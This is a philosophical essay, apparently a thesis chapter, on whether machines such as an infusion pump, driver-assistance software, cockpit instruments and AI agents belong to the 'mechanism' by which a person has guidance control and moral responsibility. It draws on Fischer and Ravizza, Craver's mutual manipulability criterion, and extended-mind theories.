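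Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, show that a person can be responsible for one stage and not another. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot stop it, but she deflects it towards a less populous part of the city. Joan is responsible for deflecting the missile and for its hitting one area rather than another, but not for the bombing of Washington, because that would have happened whatever she did.

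Omissions work in the same way. Fischer describes John, who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Similarly, an operator who ignores an emergency stop button without knowing it is broken is responsible for not trying to stop the machine, but not for failing to stop it.

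On this account, a person can act *through* a ship, a car or an infusion pump. The machine needn't respond to reasons, as long as a different movement by the person would have led to a different result. This test works well for simple tools, but it seems too easy for an autonomous weapon to pass. Suppose a weapon cannot tell farm workers from soldiers and kills a group of farm workers. They would have lived if the commander had not launched it, so the outer stage is sensitive to what she did. But the weapon selects and misidentifies its targets after her last movement, and the test does not take that into account.

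Fischer and Ravizza can account for the weapon's blindness in another way. According to *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023), their 1998 book adds a condition on responsibility for a consequence understood as a particular event with its own causal history. It must be reasonable to expect the agent to believe that the event will, or may, result from her act. If the commander could not have foreseen such a mistake, she is not responsible for those deaths, and we have to examine what the designers or her superiors did. The blindness is then relevant to what people should have known about the weapon, but it never counts as a defect in the mechanism that decided to kill.

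If the weapon is part of the mechanism, its blindness counts as a defect in the mechanism. The commander may then lack control over the killing even if her own judgement is excellent. A machine can also supply responsiveness that a person lacks, as when an alarm wakes a sleepy guard. I think the best argument for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's decision to include machines is that machines now make distinctions that people used to make, and a test of control should check whether they make them well. But a person's control may then depend on parts of the mechanism she has never heard of.

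The two-stage account also has trouble when several people contribute to a result. Van de Poel and Sand discuss Gunnar Björnsson's case of three people who, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it. If we hold the other two people's behaviour fixed, no one person could have saved the lake by holding back, so all three are excused under the test. The same would happen if a hospital cancelled a dose only when both the nurse and the pharmacist objected, and neither did.

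Van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that the person's act make a difference in some possible situation, though they suspect this may be too weak. Fischer and Ravizza had already said in 1992 that their definition was meant for individuals, and that joint cases might require setting aside the other people's contributions.

Dividing the process into stages does not solve the problem of individuation either. Fischer admits that he has no explicit theory of when two outer processes are of the same type. He hopes that his account will be vague only where our judgements about responsibility are also vague. The bodily movement at least gives us a definite place to divide the stages, but some machines do their work before anyone moves.

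### A nurse and an automated pump

In another invented example, an automated pump calculates doses of a strong painkiller and a nurse approves each one. One night she approves a dose for a man whose kidneys have begun to fail, so the drug builds up in his body and he stops breathing. The display had shown a green mark, meaning "safe". The pump had based this on the morning's blood tests, and the screen did not show that newer results existed. The hospital's pharmacist had checked the prescription at noon. The pump's maker had received complaints about the green mark from other hospitals but had not yet changed it.

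The motor that pushes the drug into the man's vein fits into the outer stage, because it would have stayed still if the nurse had pressed "withhold". The display does not fit there, since it influenced her before she pressed anything. If it is outside the mechanism, it must be an input to her reasoning.

We can imagine ten other situations in which there is good reason to withhold the dose. In one, the patient is allergic to the drug. In another, he has already had some by mouth. How often the dose would be withheld depends on what we hold fixed.

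| Boundary | What we hold fixed | Dose withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The nurse's judgement, supplied with accurate information | 9 of 10 |
| Operator-machine | The nurse's judgement and the misleading display | 3 of 10 |
| Organisational | The nurse, the display, the pharmacy and the maker's process for correcting faults | 7 of 10 |

With the display in place, she withholds the dose only in the three situations where she can see at the bedside that something is wrong. The pharmacy would catch the problem in two more, and in another two the manufacturer's correction process would have fixed the display in time.

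Suppose a mechanism passes if it responds in at least half of the situations. The nurse alone passes. The mechanism fails when we add the display, and passes again when we also add the pharmacy and the maker. Any pass mark from four to seven gives the same pattern. With a pass mark of three or lower, all three mechanisms pass, and with eight or nine, only the nurse alone does.

The theory sets no such number. Weak reactivity requires only one suitable situation, so all three mechanisms satisfy it. Regular receptivity requires an understandable pattern, and the nurse and the display together show one, since they catch what is visible at the bedside and miss what only laboratory tests show. Under Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a mechanism that handles three situations out of ten might therefore pass. Ruling it out requires something like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's demand for sufficient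 responsiveness, or Todd and Tognazzini's repair, which requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present. Under the repair, whether a mechanism can handle failing kidneys matters more than how many situations it handles. If the pharmacist never sees blood results that arrive after noon, and the maker is slow to act on complaints about old ones, the organisation as a whole may miss them too.

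The boundary also affects why we might excuse the nurse. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, so if she passes on her own, she may still be excused because the display misled her. If the display is part of the mechanism and the mechanism fails, she lacked control. We may well decline to blame her either way, but hospital managers who want to know whether the pump is under meaningful human control would get opposite answers. They could keep the pump under the operator boundary because their nurses are competent, but they would have to withdraw it or repair the display under the operator-machine boundary.

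If they used the organisational boundary, they could also keep the pump in the mechanism, but it would be hard to say whose mechanism had passed. The nurse has never taken responsibility for the maker's correction process and may not know that it exists. Perhaps an engineer at the company understands the fault in the green mark but thinks the hospital is responsible for doses, while the head nurse accepts responsibility for doses but trusts the mark. If no single person both understands the pump and expects to answer for what it does, the arrangement may respond to seven reasons out of ten and satisfy the tracking condition, yet fail the tracing condition because it lacks such a person.

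## Can the philosophy of science say what belongs inside a mechanism?

Whether the automated pump passed depended on whether the mechanism included only the nurse, the display as well, or everything back to the manufacturer. Philosophers of science have a similar problem. Many things affect how a cell or a brain behaves, and anyone explaining that behaviour has to decide which are working parts and which are only surroundings. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver proposed a way to decide this through experiments, whereas Fischer and Ravizza relied on intuition.

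Craver is one of the *new mechanists*, who use "mechanism" in a more definite sense than Fischer and Ravizza do. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) describe a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The touch excites sensory neurons, which pass a signal through a network to motor neurons and muscles. These parts, working together this way, are the mechanism of backing away. On this view, mechanisms are always for particular things the worm does, not for the worm as such.

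Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" to mean only the way an action comes about, so they can say that Jones shot Smith after ordinary practical reasoning without knowing what practical reasoning is made of. New mechanists want to break the process down into its parts. Their work is therefore most likely to help identify what a mechanism contains, and less likely to help determine its grain or whether the same mechanism operates on another occasion.

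### Craver's criterion

A mechanism may not end at the skin or the casing. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, gives the example of the gecko, which can climb walls because millions of tiny hairs on its feet cling to the surface through weak forces between molecules. These forces depend on the wall as well as the hairs, so the mechanism of clinging arguably extends beyond the gecko. But a strong connection to the behaviour is not enough to make something part of the mechanism. A toaster depends completely on an electrical generator, and nobody thinks the generator is part of the toasting mechanism.

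Craver's idea is that a component and the whole must each make a difference to the other, which he calls *mutual manipulability*. The relation he wants to detect, between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts that make it up, is *constitutive relevance*. Suppose that a system *S* behaves in a certain way and that *X* is active while it does so. *X*'s activity is a component of *S*'s behaviour if:

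1. *X* is part of *S*;
2. some intervention on *X*'s activity changes *S*'s behaviour; and
3. some intervention on *S*'s behaviour changes *X*'s activity.

The interventions must be "ideal" in a sense Craver takes from the philosopher James Woodward. If we change one thing to find out whether it affects another, any effect our intervention has on the second must come through the first.

Kaplan illustrates both directions with research on touch. In the 1960s, neuroscientists vibrated the skin of monkeys and found that certain neurons in the brain fired in time with the vibrations. In 1998, another group trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with an electric current applied directly to those neurons. The monkeys did just as well. The first experiment showed that the neurons' activity changes when the monkeys' sense of touch is engaged, and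 the second showed that stimulating the neurons can produce the monkeys' judgements. Together, the results are good evidence that the neurons are part of how monkeys tell vibrations apart.

The mutual manipulability criterion is supposed to exclude background conditions because they affect a person's performance without being affected by it. Krickel (2020), in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, points out that a change in gravity could affect how someone performs a memory task, but changing the person's performance will not change gravity. The criterion also excludes side effects, because changing them does not change the performance. Blood flow in parts of the brain increases during a mental task, but Craver argues that people could still do the task if we prevented the increase.

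Philosophers disagree about what such a failure shows. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, read the three conditions as necessary as well as sufficient, so anything that fails one of them is outside the mechanism. Craver and colleagues maintain that the conditions are only sufficient. On their reading, we can exclude something only if neither kind of intervention has any effect, and the question stays open if just one kind does. Whether gravity is a component would then stay open too, which is awkward for a test meant to separate components from background.

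### A car with driver assistance

Craver and his critics wrote about worms, plants and brains, not about blame, so we have to extend the criterion ourselves. Imagine a car with a camera, software that classifies objects in its pictures, and a chime that warns the driver when something is in the way. The driver does the braking. One wet evening, a girl on a scooter rolls out from behind a van. The software takes a second to classify her as a person, and then the chime sounds. The driver is looking at the navigation screen and decides not to brake, because litter has set off the chime twice that day. A moment later the driver looks up, sees the girl and brakes, but the car hits the girl and breaks her leg.

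We first have to choose a system and a behaviour. Here the system is the car with its driver, and the behaviour is braking for things in the car's path. Engineers can't rerun the evening, but they can put the same car and driver on a test track, roll a dummy into the road and test the candidates one at a time.

| Candidate | Part of the system? | If we change it, does the braking change? | If we make the car brake for a dummy, does it change? | Result |
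|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's attention | Yes | Yes, a phone call delays the braking | Yes, it shifts to the dummy | Passes |
| Camera classifier | Yes | Yes, a slower one delays the warning | Yes, its output changes from "clear" to "person" | Passes |
| Alert | Yes | Usually, because she brakes when she hears it | Yes, it sounds | Passes, with a doubt |
| Road surface | Only if the system includes the road | Yes, the car takes longer to stop on ice | Hardly at all | Unclear |
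| Maker's training team | No | Yes, other training pictures would have produced a different classifier | No, the team finished its work last year | Fails on the stricter reading |

The alert is a doubtful case because switching it off makes no difference if the driver has already seen the dummy. Craver and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with kidneys. Either kidney can regulate blood concentration alone, so removing one may have no visible effect even though both were working. Many safety devices are backups of this sort, and an experimenter could easily overlook them.

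The road surface is harder to classify. It looks like a background condition because it is just as slippery whether or not a dummy is in the way. But tyres grip a road much as a gecko's feet grip a wall, and if the wall belongs to the mechanism of clinging, the road may belong to the mechanism of braking. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, discuss the friction between a bicycle and the road. The only general reason they can find for leaving it out, while including a fixed piece of the frame, is that the frame is part of the bicycle and the road isn't. We can use the same reason to leave the road out of the car's braking mechanism only if we have already decided that the system is the car without the road.

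The training team chose the pictures the classifier learned from, and the classifier might have recognised the girl sooner if more of them had shown scooters. But nothing that happens on the track can change what the team did last year. For Baumgartner and Gebharter, this puts the team outside the mechanism. Strictly, Craver and colleagues' reading leaves the question open, although even a better experiment could not show events on the track affecting the team's earlier choices.

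### Changing a whole without touching its parts

Rolling out a dummy is not really an intervention on the car's braking as a whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no such intervention is possible, because the behaviour of a whole cannot change unless some of its parts change. A mimosa, for example, folds its leaves when touched because certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Anything that makes the plant fold also acts directly on some of these parts, which breaks Woodward's rule against separate routes. Condition 3 therefore cannot be met. We could avoid this by saying that wholes and parts cause each other, but most new mechanists reject that because they think a cause must be distinct from its effect.

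Craver and colleagues respond by intervening at the start of the process instead. Let *I* be the condition that sets off the behaviour and *O* the condition in which it ends. They hold that four results are together enough to show that *X*'s activity is a component:

1. When *I* occurs and we block *X*'s activity, *O* changes or does not occur.
2. When we stimulate *X*'s activity, *O* occurs.
3. When *I* occurs and *O* follows, *X*'s activity occurs too.
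4. *X*'s activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and within an overlapping range.

Without the last requirement, engineers could show that a deafening siren makes the driver brake and conclude that a soft chime does too. All of these are ordinary experiments on causes and effects, and Craver and colleagues take them to show that *X* lies *causally between* *I* and *O*. This idea handles the case of the training team better than the original criterion did, because work that ended last year cannot lie between the girl appearing and the car stopping.

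It deals less well with the driver's attention. If the engineers make her more attentive on an empty road, she doesn't brake, so the second result is missing. Her *noticing* an obstacle is narrower and does pass, since the engineers could make her notice one on an empty road by projecting an image, and she would brake. Her general alertness is more like the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component but admit that their experiments cannot detect it, since nobody can make a bicycle move by stimulating its bracket. This is a serious limitation if we care about responsibility, because one of the first things we would want to know is how alert the driver was.

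Baumgartner and Casini object that the four results are only sufficient for inclusion, so a missing result never shows that something is outside the mechanism. In a dispute about whether a device is part of someone's thinking, the test can only support including it. They also find the idea of lying causally between *I* and *O* too ambiguous to settle what to exclude. If it covers standing conditions such as the bracket, it also seems to cover gravity and the weather.

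Baumgartner and Casini also describe a system that produces all four results even though *I* never influences *O* through *X*. Suppose a chime detects obstacles only in daylight but can be set off by glare at night, and the driver heeds it only at night. Engineers who tested each link under the conditions in which it works could get all four results, but an obstacle would never make the driver brake by setting off the chime. To avoid this mistake, Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the conditions fixed, blocking the other routes from *I* to *O*, and checking whether changing *I* still changes *O*.

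This criticism is especially relevant to guidance control, which depends on the actual sequence of events. On the evening of the accident, the driver dismissed the chime and braked because she saw the girl. If she would have braked at the same moment without the chime, it was not part of what stopped the car that evening, however well it performed on the track.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that defines a whole's components using the fact that we can't intervene on the whole without also changing some of its parts. Roughly, the components are a smallest set of parts such that every cause that changes the whole also changes at least one of them. This excludes the bicycle's bracket and presumably the road. But to apply the definition, we must already know what counts as a part of the whole, and no number of experiments can rule out a cause that changes the whole without changing anything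 in the set.

### Eyes, arms and a driver's foot

Philosophers have used Craver's criterion in a related debate about whether thinking can include things outside the brain. Kaplan recommended it as a neutral test because each side had relied on assumptions about cognition that the other rejected. In an experiment he uses as an example, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. They often looked at the pattern before picking up a block and again before putting it down, apparently to avoid remembering both its colour and its position. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, the task took about three times as long.

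Gillett, Whyte and colleagues apply the revised test to this experiment in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022). The process starts with the instructions and the arrangement of blocks and ends with the person's performance. Eye movements occur in between, and preventing them changes the performance. They conclude that the eye movements serve a function we would normally attribute to memory in the brain. They present the criterion as a way to gather evidence about components, not as a theory of what components are, and argue that the objection about wholes and parts does not affect the new version.

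Krickel objects that arm movements also pass the test. If we hold people's arms still, they copy differently, and if we change the pattern, their arms move differently. Yet nobody would take this to show that thinking extends into the arms in any interesting sense. Krickel calls this the *challenge of trivial extendedness*. Her solution is to vary how people display the ability. If they described the pattern aloud instead of moving blocks, arm movements would no longer be involved, but eye movements plausibly still would be. Only what is involved in every such variation counts as a component of the thinking. Gillett and colleagues accept that some such requirement is needed.

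The driver's right foot is like the arms. It passes the tests for braking, and so do the brake pads, but neither decided anything. To apply Krickel's solution, suppose the driver could also have responded by steering or sounding the horn. Her foot is involved only in braking, whereas noticing the girl is involved in all three responses. But if the driver notices obstacles because of the chime, the chime and the classifier are also involved in all three. So Krickel's solution removes the equipment that carries out a decision but keeps the equipment that informs it, which is the equipment we were unsure about.

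### Late braking or a decision not to brake

So far we have assumed that we are explaining the car's braking. Kaiser explains in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that if we describe the phenomenon differently, we get different components and a different boundary. "The car braked late" and "the driver decided not to brake" are both true of the accident, but the late braking runs from the girl's appearance until the car stops, while the decision runs from the chime until the driver dismisses it.

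| Candidate | "The car braked late" | "The driver decided not to brake" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera classifier | Component, if the chime affected when she braked | Earlier cause |
| Alert | Component, if it affected when she braked | Input that starts the process |
| Driver's judgement about false alarms | Component, if she would otherwise have braked at the chime | Component |
| Foot and brakes | Components | Outside |
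| Road surface | Unclear | Outside |
| Maker's training team | Outside | Outside |

Even the training team can be a component if we choose a suitable phenomenon. Suppose we want to explain how the maker's cars became better at stopping for scooters over a year. Accident reports change what the team does, and the team's work changes the cars.

Kaiser describes a disagreement among new mechanists about what this means. Some think that scientists impose boundaries on mechanisms to suit their own purposes. Realists reply that scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it precisely, the world settles where its mechanism ends. The realist answer works well enough in biology, because two researchers with different interests can simply explain different things. It is less satisfactory when we have to decide whether one driver had control over one accident. (Whether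 our interests may settle which phenomenon to choose is a further question.)

Fischer and Ravizza do narrow the choice, because their mechanism ends with a bodily movement. *O* is then the driver pressing or not pressing the pedal, and the brakes and the road are not components because they play their part only afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are interested in what the whole system does, so for them *O* could be the car stopping, in which case the brakes are components.

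But this still doesn't tell us where the process starts. If *I* is the girl's appearance, the classifier and the chime come between *I* and *O* and may be components. If *I* is the sound of the chime, they cannot be, because Craver and colleagues place *I* itself outside the mechanism and the classifier has already run by then. The choice of starting point can therefore determine whether the software is part of the mechanism, and no experiment on the test track can make that choice.

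Even if we agreed on where a mechanism starts, we would still have to say what *kind* of mechanism had operated. Craver and colleagues' account covers particular processes and leaves types of process to later work. They also admit having no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, although their fourth requirement depends on one. The generality problem that Conee and Feldman raised therefore remains unsolved.

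We would also need to ask how the components respond to *reasons*. Engineers who cut the wire to the chime may learn that the braking depends on it, but not whether the mechanism responds differently to good and bad reasons to brake. To learn that, they would have to leave the wire intact and compare, for example, how the mechanism responds to a child in the road and to a paper bag. Some components of the braking, such as the brake pads, don't make this distinction.

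Being outside the mechanism does not excuse anyone either. If the training team knew that its classifier was slow to recognise people on scooters and released it anyway, the team might well be more to blame than the driver, even though it was not part of the process that ran that evening.

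## Does extended or distributed cognition put machines inside the deciding mechanism?

Track tests can show that a driver's braking depends on a camera and a chime, but not where her decision begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had another reason for including machines in the deciding mechanism, the idea that a person's mind can extend into the things around her. If a device is literally part of someone's thinking, it seems natural to count it as part of that mechanism.

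### Otto and his notebook

The best-known argument for this view is in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a player needs about a second to turn a shape in her imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose a button and turn the shape on the screen. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently. According to their *parity principle*, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking were it inside the head.

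They then apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook serves the same function for him as memory does for Inga.

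In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers don't count everything we consult as part of our minds. They count Otto's notebook as part of his because it has four features, though they are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. We can check whether the ranking software in the emergency department has these features too.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The nurse's software |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without it when it is relevant | She uses it for every patient |
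| Easy availability | He can find an entry at once | She sees the ranking at once, but not what the software failed to consider |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads | On a busy night she often does, though her job is to check |
| Past endorsement | He wrote the entry because he accepted it | None, because each ranking is new |

Automatic endorsement has an odd consequence here. If the nurse checks each ranking carefully, the software is less clearly part of her mind, and if she confirms everything without thinking, it is more clearly part of it. A hospital that wants real supervision therefore wants her not to treat the software as Otto treats his notebook. (How people actually treat advice from AI is a separate question with its own evidence.)

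It also makes the mechanism hard to hold fixed. To test the nurse's responsiveness, we imagine the woman with jaw pain arriving grey and sweating. The nurse would probably become suspicious and stop accepting the ranking automatically. By this standard, the software would no longer count as part of her thinking, and we would be testing a different mechanism, much as we seemed to be when a surge of energy made Brown refuse his drug.

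The parity principle leads to a different answer than the four features do. The software is more like the Tetris button than the notebook, because it works out a result instead of only storing information. If a part of the nurse's brain turned age and vital signs into a sense of urgency, we would call that part of her judgement.

Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, treats integration as a matter of degree that depends on how much a person trusts a tool, how easily she can interpret it, how far it has adapted to her, and whether information flows both ways. Someone who writes a list of pros and cons and keeps revising it extends her moral reasoning onto the paper. An engineer who looks up a professional code of ethics only gets support from it, because other people wrote it and the information flows one way. The nurse's ranking is closer to the code. But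 Heersmink admits there is no clear tipping point, and much of the software operators use probably falls between the clear cases.

### A cockpit that remembers

Otto is one person with one notebook. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a case with two people and many instruments, after flying as an observer in airline cockpits more than 100 times. An airliner must slow down to land, but at low speed its wings don't produce enough lift unless the crew extends panels called flaps and slats. The right speed for each change in these panels depends on the aircraft's weight, and flying too slowly can be fatal.

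In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how MD-80 jet crews manage this. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a gauge, finds the card printed for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the panels retracted and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully extended. The pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the main speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when the needle approaches a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next change.

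Hutchins argues that with a speed bug, the pilot no longer has to remember the number and only has to see whether a needle is near a marker. He therefore rejects the usual description of the bug as an aid to the pilot's memory. When he says that the cockpit remembers, he means that the card, the markers, the spoken numbers and the two pilots together preserve the speeds until the crew needs them, not that the cockpit is conscious.

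The cockpit's memory differs from one person's extended mind because it belongs to neither pilot. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can be part of another's memory, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him, but the memory she extends is still John's. As Heersmink explains, theories of extended cognition put one person at the centre, while Hutchins's *distributed cognition* may have several centres or none.

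Hutchins chose the cockpit as his unit because he wanted to explain how crews handle speeds, and with another question he might have chosen a larger unit. In later work that Heersmink quotes, Hutchins proposed that boundaries depend on how densely information flows. This principle is a poor guide to responsibility. The automated pump showed the nurse only a green mark, and that small amount of information may have determined whether a man got a fatal dose.

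### From thinking to responsibility

To get from these theories to a conclusion about responsibility, we need an argument like this:

1. A device can be part of the thinking that leads to a person's decision.
2. Whatever is part of that thinking is part of what the person answers for.
3. So a person can answer for what a device contributed, and the device belongs in the mechanism we test.

The second premise is doubtful even if Clark and Chalmers have established the first. Judith's implanted desire was inside her head and played a part in her decision, yet Fischer and Ravizza deny that she is responsible for the attack. If something inside a person's head can contribute to her thinking without being her own in the relevant sense, so can something outside it.

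Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, also argue that what makes up someone's thinking is a separate question from what makes up the agent. They imagine Riku, who cannot read other people's emotions until he wears a smart helmet that detects them. With the helmet, he can fairly be held responsible in situations where he could not be before. They also imagine Reko, whose AI assistant plans his day so thoroughly that he is no longer in charge of his own choices. Both devices are closely integrated with their users. But Telakivi and colleagues suggest that the helmet is part of Riku as an agent, because it helps give him the capacities of a moral agent, while the assistant is external to Reko and suppresses his.

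This is plausible about Riku and Reko, but it would be a bad rule for guidance control. If a device counts as part of the mechanism only when it improves the person's capacities, no mechanism can fail because of a bad device. The pump's display, for example, would stop being part of the mechanism whenever it misled the nurse.

### Can the whole system be responsible?

Some writers would hold the person and the device jointly responsible. Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility and assigned it to combinations of people and things. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without bearing any moral responsibility for it.

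Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, then clarified that he did not hold objects responsible by themselves. In his example, one murderer lures a victim into the street and another runs him down with a car. Hanson agrees that only the murderers knew what they were doing and could choose. But without the car there would have been no killing to be responsible for. He concludes that responsibility lies with the *extended agency* made up of the two murderers and the car.

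This doesn't follow. There would have been no killing without the victim either, but the victim is not part of what is responsible. Hanson says we can disregard factors that are constant or make little difference, such as gravity or the model of the car, but neither is true of the victim.

Hanson has a better argument, which uses the example of a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and eventually becomes president with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibilities grow enormously although she is the same person, and Hanson explains this by saying she has joined three different extended agencies. A simpler explanation is that she can do more harm and so has to take more care.

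Hanson also discusses Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donor organs. If such a system learned from experience, he argues, it might become impossible to separate what the people did from what the computers did. We would then have to hold the whole responsible, just as we blame a person without first separating the effects of his genes and upbringing. This is a good reason to investigate such a system as a whole. But a person can understand blame and change in response to it, whatever part his genes played, and it is unclear whether anything other than the doctors could do so for a combination of doctors and computers.

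Heersmink makes a similar point about punishment. Hanson says that taking a toy away from a child who misuses it breaks up an offending partnership. Heersmink replies that only the child minds being separated from the other. He accepts that a person and a well-integrated tool can form an extended agent, but he thinks only the human at its centre can answer for what it does. When Apple introduced its own maps in 2012, the software directed some drivers in Alaska onto an airport taxiway. Heersmink would hold the designers responsible, and to some degree drivers who followed such directions, but not the software.

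Heersmink is also wary of theories of *distributed morality*, which spread moral action over people and technology. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound scans share in moral agency because they reveal conditions in a foetus that parents have to decide about. Luciano Floridi describes a bank card that sends small sums to charity, so thousands of trivial purchases add up to something morally significant. In both cases the outcome would be different without the technology, but Heersmink denies that this makes the technology part of a moral system. The scan is an input to the parents' reasoning, and the parents decide. If affecting the outcome were enough, we would get "moral bloat", with agency spread over far too many objects.

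If responsibility stays with humans, Hanson's conclusion is wrong, but machines could still be part of the deciding mechanism, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold.

### Coupled to the mind or part of it?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject even the first premise. They insist that "the mind is still in the head" (quoted in Carter and Andrada 2024, *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*). They object that something can be *coupled* to a process, or interact closely with it, without being part of it. Otto's thinking may just use his notebook, as a toaster uses the generator that powers it. They add that the marks in the notebook have meaning only because people have given it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own.

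Clark answered in 2008, in a passage that Heersmink quotes, that coupling is meant to give a notebook a role in a larger routine that we call thinking, not to make the notebook itself think. This seems a fair reply to the complaint that notebooks can't think, since a single neuron presumably can't either. But we still need to know which roles make something a part rather than a tool. Clark and Chalmers's four features are one answer, and mutual manipulability is another.

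Carter and Andrada support extended cognition with an example in which Otto drives from New York to Los Angeles, relying on his notebook to stay on Interstate 70. He is surely driving to Los Angeles intentionally. Many philosophers hold that to do something intentionally, a person must know that she is doing it, or at least know how to do it. If so, some of the knowledge that gives Otto control over his journey is in the notebook. Carter and Andrada don't commit themselves to this requirement, and a critic could say that Otto only needs to read the notebook at the right moments. Still, the example makes it hard to insist that everything that gives a person control must be in her head.

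This dispute matters less for guidance control than it might seem to, because Fischer doesn't require every part of a mechanism to be mental. The pump's display could be part of the mechanism that produced the nurse's decision even if Adams and Aizawa are right that minds don't extend into such devices. Proving them wrong wouldn't settle whether the mechanism was the nurse's own, which guidance control also requires.

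### Who owns a shared mechanism?

Otto can make his notebook his own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. He knows that he acts on what he has written and that his actions affect others, and he can accept that they may resent or thank him for those actions. If he writes down the wrong address and keeps a friend waiting, he owes an apology, as Inga would if she had misremembered. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had tampered with, and leave the question open. Fischer and Ravizza could say that he has taken responsibility for acting on his own notes but not for acting on forgeries.

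It is much harder to say who owns the cockpit's memory. Suppose the pilot who is not flying picks the card for a much lighter aircraft. She reads out the speeds, and both pilots set their markers. When they later compare the markers with each other and with the card, everything matches because all the speeds came from the wrong card. Their procedure responds well to a misplaced marker but badly to a wrong card. The weight gauge, a few inches above the card, would reveal the mistake, but neither pilot looks at it again, and the aircraft comes in too slowly and lands hard.

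The pilot who chose the card can own her choice, and her colleague can own his decision to rely on it. If no one owns more than that, we have two mechanisms to test rather than one. Perhaps the captain could take responsibility for the whole procedure if he understood it well enough, but this becomes less plausible as the mechanism grows to include the airline that wrote the procedure and the company that printed the cards. Fischer and Ravizza require a person's view of himself to rest on evidence, and a captain has little evidence about how the cards are printed. His rank may make him answerable for the landing without giving him this understanding.

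The remaining possibility is that the group itself is the owner. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) raises the question of whether wider entities could bear responsibility alongside individuals or instead of them, and *Socializing Responsibility* argues that several people or an institution may together form a responsible agent. An airline might do something like taking responsibility by publicly accepting blame, investigating its errors and changing its procedures. Two pilots who met that morning have no comparable way to do this as a pair, so for a crew it seems better to say that each pilot owns a part.

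### Generative AI and systems that act by themselves

Generative AI fits the Otto example less well than a notebook does, because it produces things its user has never seen, let alone endorsed. This does not trouble Andy Clark, who argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems out of biological and other resources is part of human nature, and that we should judge AI's threats and promises with this in mind. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), think we need a new category. They use "midtended" for a process between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended cognition, which brings in outside resources. For example, a writer may accept a sentence from an AI system that she had not thought of but that continues what she was trying to say. It is unclear whether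 she has expressed her own intention or adopted a new one.

In both kinds of case, a person is still thinking with the system. Other systems act on their own, and Telakivi and colleagues exclude these from what they call AI-extenders, which are never autonomous by themselves. On their view, a person with an extender is a single extended agent, but a person working with an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot, is not.

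That is a definition, however, and initiative alone can't be what matters, because Nell Wooden had plenty of it and Clark and Chalmers still count her as a possible part of her husband's memory. It matters more whether she supplied something for his thinking or acted in his place. When she told him a name, he greeted the person himself. If she had accepted a job for him while he slept, her acceptance would not have been part of his extended mind. If he had authorised her to accept it, he would answer for the authorisation.

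Suppose a hospital's AI agent notices at night that a ward is full and discharges a patient while the nurse in charge is asleep at home. The agent may act on rules she helped to write, but it isn't part of any thinking she is doing. Clark and Chalmers's argument requires the person and the device to be interacting with each other at the time, and here they aren't. The same is true of an autonomous weapon that selects its targets after the commander's last decision. So the extended mind thesis gives the least support for counting machines as part of the deciding mechanism in the case of autonomous weapons, which is where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began.

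## Is AI advice an input to a person's decision or part of what decides?

Many AI systems only make recommendations, and a doctor, judge or military officer decides whether to follow them. That person is awake and thinking while deciding, so the question is how much of the thinking that leads to the decision is her own.

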